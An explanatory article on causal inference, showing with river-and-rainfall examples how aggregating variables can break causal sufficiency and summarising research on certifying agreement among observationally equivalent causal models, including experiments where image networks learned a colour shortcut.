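A data set that contains every common cause can lose that property when an analyst condenses it. Suppose a utility records rainfall, two western rivers and two eastern ones. Rain affects one river on each side, an hour later in the east, and all four rivers have independent noise with variance 0.25. The five series are causally sufficient. The analyst then adds up the rivers on each side and drops the rainfall record. The western total has variance 1.5 and a covariance of 1 with the eastern total an hour later, so the best forecast of the eastern total gives the western total a weight of 0.67, although no water flows between the two sides.

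Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026), in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, prove that in linear models without cancelling effects, the summary variables lose causal sufficiency exactly when some detailed variable outside the summaries influences two of them along paths that don't pass through a third. The remedy is to add summary variables that capture the shared influences.

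Adding up the shared causes is not always enough. Suppose there are two independent rain gauges, R₁ and R₂, each with variance 1, and

- west = R₁ + 2R₂ + noise
- east = 2R₁ + R₂ + noise

where each noise term has variance 0.25. A forecaster of the eastern river that receives both gauges gives the western river a weight of 0. One that receives only total rainfall, R₁ + R₂, gives it a weight of −0.67. For a given total, more rain at the second gauge means less at the first, which raises the west and lowers the east. Massidda and colleagues show that two variables can share a summary only if they affect the other summaries in the same proportions.

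They also provide an algorithm that finds the missing summaries, but it requires the causal graph of the detailed variables. Neuroscientists who average thousands of voxels into regions do not have that graph, so they can't easily tell whether averaging has introduced a hidden cause.

### Answers that all the candidates share

When several causal models fit the same records, they may all predict the same effect for some interventions. For the two rivers, the models with hidden rain, a connecting channel or both give different predictions about what happens to the second river if someone releases water into the first. They all predict that releasing water into the second river leaves the first unchanged, so a planner who needs only that prediction does not have to find out which model is right.

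Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure. They list the candidate models that fit the observations, carry out an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, and discard those that were wrong. They repeat this until the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention below a chosen cost. If the true model was on the original list, these predictions are correct, even for interventions that nobody carried out. In the river example, one accurately measured release into the first river would be enough.

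They also prove that observation alone can't provide this guarantee. For any method that only observes, there is a candidate consistent with the data for which the method's expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between candidates. More data does not reduce this minimum to zero if the candidates disagree about situations that never arise in the observations.

Their experiments used images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selected one of the other two, and the correct label depended on whether the selected digit was 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers changed a single digit or its colour, the networks' answers disagreed with the shape-based rule in 26% of cases, because the networks had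 learned to use colour.

Khanzadeh and colleagues then applied their procedure to 18 networks built so that each digit passed through a separate unit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify how a network would respond to any permitted edit up to a moderate cost. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs in which the true description of the network was among the candidates.

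If none of the candidates on the list is correct, those that remain after testing can still agree. Three of the networks had a hidden shortcut that bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, and the cost limit was higher, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. This happened because the procedure tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they all made the same wrong prediction about that unit. Testing twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false certificates. A list of candidates that all assume causal sufficiency could fail in the same way.
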